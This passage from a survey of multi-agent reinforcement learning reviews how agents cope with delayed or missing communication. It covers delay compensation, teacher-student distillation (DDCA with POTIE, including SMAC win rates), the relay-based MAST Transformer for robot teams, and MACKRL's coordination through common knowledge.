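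Delayed messages can be as damaging as lost ones. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) tested an ordinary PPO controller that received its observations over a network. The controller's reward fell by 35% to 45% under fixed delays, and by an average of 80% under random delays based on 5G measurements.

If the delay is always k steps, the controller can in principle compensate by also taking its last k actions as input, which help it work out what has happened in the meantime. *CALF* (2026) warns that the number of possible inputs then grows exponentially with k. For ten robots with five actions each, every extra step of delay multiplies that number by 9,765,625. A neural network needs only ten more actions as input for each extra step, but it still has to learn their effects. *CALF* adds that earlier studies consistently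 found that policies trained with delays were more robust.

Other methods try to repair the delayed information. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) adds a filter that estimates the current situation from old messages, without retraining the policy. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their communication partners by comparing the benefit of a message with the cost of its delay. Their method did better on average than other communication methods on SMAC and on MPE tasks in which agents couldn't see their teammates. These methods may work less well on real networks. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) points out that such studies usually fix the delays in advance, and that most test only in simulators or on specific tasks.

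### Distilling a centralised teacher into distributed students

If the agents can't communicate at all when they act, a centralised policy can still help train them. In distillation, a centralised "teacher" first learns with access to the joint observation. The algorithm records the action the teacher chooses for each agent in each situation, then trains a distributed "student" to predict that action from the agent's own history. After training, the agents use only the student.

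A student can't learn to make choices that depend on information it never receives. In the warehouse example, the teacher chooses robot A's shelf based on where robot B is, but a student that can't see B receives the same input wherever B is. It can learn how often each shelf is the right choice, but not which one is right in a given situation.

Copying an excellent teacher can even produce a worse policy than the students could have learned for themselves. In the example of the two rescuers with unreliable signals, each student sees only its own signal, which usually matches the planner's choice, so it learns to follow that signal. But if the penalty for splitting up is 20 points, the students would score higher by ignoring their signals. They can't learn this by copying the planner, because it never splits the rescuers up and so acts the same way whatever the penalty.

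Wojtala and colleagues try to narrow this "imitation gap" by training the teacher and the student together, which they call tutoring. POTIE is the teacher. The student has the same network without the Transformer and learns to pick the action that POTIE values most highly. Their method, DDCA, makes two changes to ordinary distillation:

- At each step of data collection, either the teacher or the student controls the whole team. The teacher's share falls from 100% to 1% over roughly the first three-quarters of training in the StarCraft tasks, so the student gets practice in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.
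- When the algorithm estimates the value of the next step, it uses the student's choice of action half the time. The teacher can then learn to avoid situations that only a fully informed team could handle.

Neither change would help the rescuers, because their game ends after one step. In longer tasks, the student often did well. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds. CADP is an earlier method that lets agents share observations during training and gradually phases out the sharing.

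| Task | QMIX | CADP | DDCA student | POTIE teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56.2 | 79.0 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 84.8 |
| Hallway | 9.7 | 12.4 | 80.4 | 96.1 |
| zerg_10_vs_11 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 |

The SMAC battles in the first two rows had shorter time limits than usual, which makes them harder. The student's lead over its teacher on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is smaller than the variation between runs. On 6h_vs_8z, the student's results had a standard deviation of 32.4 points, and it did better without the two changes.

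Distillation is useful when a good distributed policy exists but is hard to find by trial and error, as in the Hallway task. Three agents start in separate corridors and must all step into a shared goal at the same moment. They can do this without communicating if each walks to the end of its corridor, waits there and enters at an agreed time. None of the 13 CTDE algorithms that Wojtala and colleagues tried solved the task, but the teacher made a good policy much easier to find.

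The student kept only a third of the teacher's lead over QMIX on zerg_10_vs_11, a SMACv2 battle with random unit types and starting positions. A fixed convention is probably less useful there, because the right action depends more on what the other agents can see.

Matsunaga and colleagues object to teacher-student methods in general, but don't discuss POTIE. They argue that these methods inherit the massive action spaces and prohibitive communication overhead of centralised execution, because they assume that a joint policy can control the team during training. The objection is strong if the team has to learn in the real world. In a simulator, however, communication overhead is negligible, and POTIE avoids the large action space by giving each agent its own action values. The imitation gap is the more serious problem, since a better simulator doesn't remove it.

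### Running the joint policy on whatever arrives

Agents that can communicate some of the time don't have to give up shared information altogether. In MAST, the robots pass messages from neighbour to neighbour, and each runs a copy of the same Transformer on whatever has reached it:

1. Each robot encodes its own observation as a vector and sends the vector to nearby robots with its position.
2. The robots relay the vectors they receive and keep only the newest one from each teammate.
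3. Each robot applies self-attention to all the vectors it has, using the relative positions of the robots.
4. It turns its own output vector into an action and ignores the other outputs.

When a teammate is missing, the policy receives one fewer observation vector. If the communication network connects all the robots without delay, each robot has the joint observation. If the network splits into separate groups, each group acts on its own members' observations.

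Owerko and colleagues trained MAST by imitation. In the navigation task, 100 robots had to occupy 100 goals in a square kilometre, and the network copied a central planner that had access to every position. Each robot saw only the three nearest robots and goals, and could receive messages directly only from its three nearest neighbours.

During training, they saved computation by running the network once for the whole team instead of once per robot. This would normally let every robot use every observation, so they added a connectivity mask that allows attention between two robots only if a chain of links connects them. For example, if robots 1 to 3 form one connected group and robots 4 to 6 another, the mask blocks all attention between the groups.

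The mask lowered performance somewhat under ideal conditions but made the policy far more robust. Without it, robots occupied about 90% of the goals under central execution, but only just over 80% when each ran its own copy and every relay took one second. With the mask, they occupied about 85% in both cases. At one second per relay, a message that has passed through five robots is five seconds old, and its sender may have moved 25 metres. Owerko and colleagues suggest that this delay does little harm because distant robots rarely affect what a robot should do next.

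The masked version also occupied more goals than a conventional matching algorithm that used information from up to eight links away without any delay, although MAST was slower for the first 200 seconds. It did better when the network was better connected, occupying over 90% of the goals when the robots started out scattered but less than 80% when they started in clusters of 25 with few links between them.

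In the second task, 32 robots with a radio range of 256 metres spread out to monitor the important parts of a square about one kilometre wide. MAST did better than a hand-designed controller that knew all the robots' positions and everything that any of them had sensed. The two also use information differently, so limited range may still reduce performance.

All of these tests were in simulation, with a single training run for each version of MAST in the navigation task. The communication model includes delay and limited range, but not random message loss. Relaying also increases traffic. In the navigation task, each robot encodes an observation of 14 numbers as a vector of 256. If every robot passed on the newest vector from every teammate once a second, the team would send up to 83 megabits per second. Since all robots share the encoder's weights, they could relay the original observations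 instead and encode them on arrival, which would reduce this to about 5 megabits per second.

### Coordinating on common knowledge

Robots that act on different sets of messages can still make incompatible plans. Suppose robot A plans to take the first shelf and leave the second to robot B, but B missed A's last message and computes a plan with the shelves swapped. Both then go to the first shelf.

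An acknowledgement doesn't fully solve this. If B confirms that it received A's message, B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if A confirms the confirmation, A is in the same position. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Rubinstein that any finite number of such steps can be too few for coordination. The robots need common knowledge, which means that both know a fact, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

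The MACKRL method has agents coordinate using only common knowledge, which they can have without exchanging messages. If agents A and B see each other and know how far each can see, both can work out which objects they can both see. If agent C can see A and B but they can't see C, C has no common knowledge with them.

MACKRL chooses actions in three stages. A pair selector divides the team into pairs, using only what all agents know in common. For each pair, a second policy uses what those two agents know in common to either pick a joint action or leave each agent to decide alone. Agents that decide alone use their full histories. Both members of a pair compute the pair's decision separately and get the same answer because they use the same inputs and policy.

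In a small test, a coin toss decided which of two reward tables applied. Each agent could see the result 75% of the time, and the test varied how often the result was common knowledge. MACKRL performed as well as independently learning agents when it never was, and as well as a centralised policy when it always was. In between, it did better than the independent agents but no better than the centralised policy. Its performance declined gradually when random errors made the agents disagree about what was common knowledge.

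On three SMAC maps with three to eight agents, MACKRL learned faster than COMA and QMIX and reached final win rates similar to QMIX's. It also did better than an actor-critic method that had the same settings but made no joint decisions for pairs. The number of ways to pair the agents grows quickly, to 10,395 for 11 agents, but limiting the selector to a random subset of them reduced performance only modestly.

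Common knowledge lets agents make joint decisions, but it doesn't give them any new information. In the game with two private bits, neither agent knows anything about the other's bit, so MACKRL could not score above 0.75 either.
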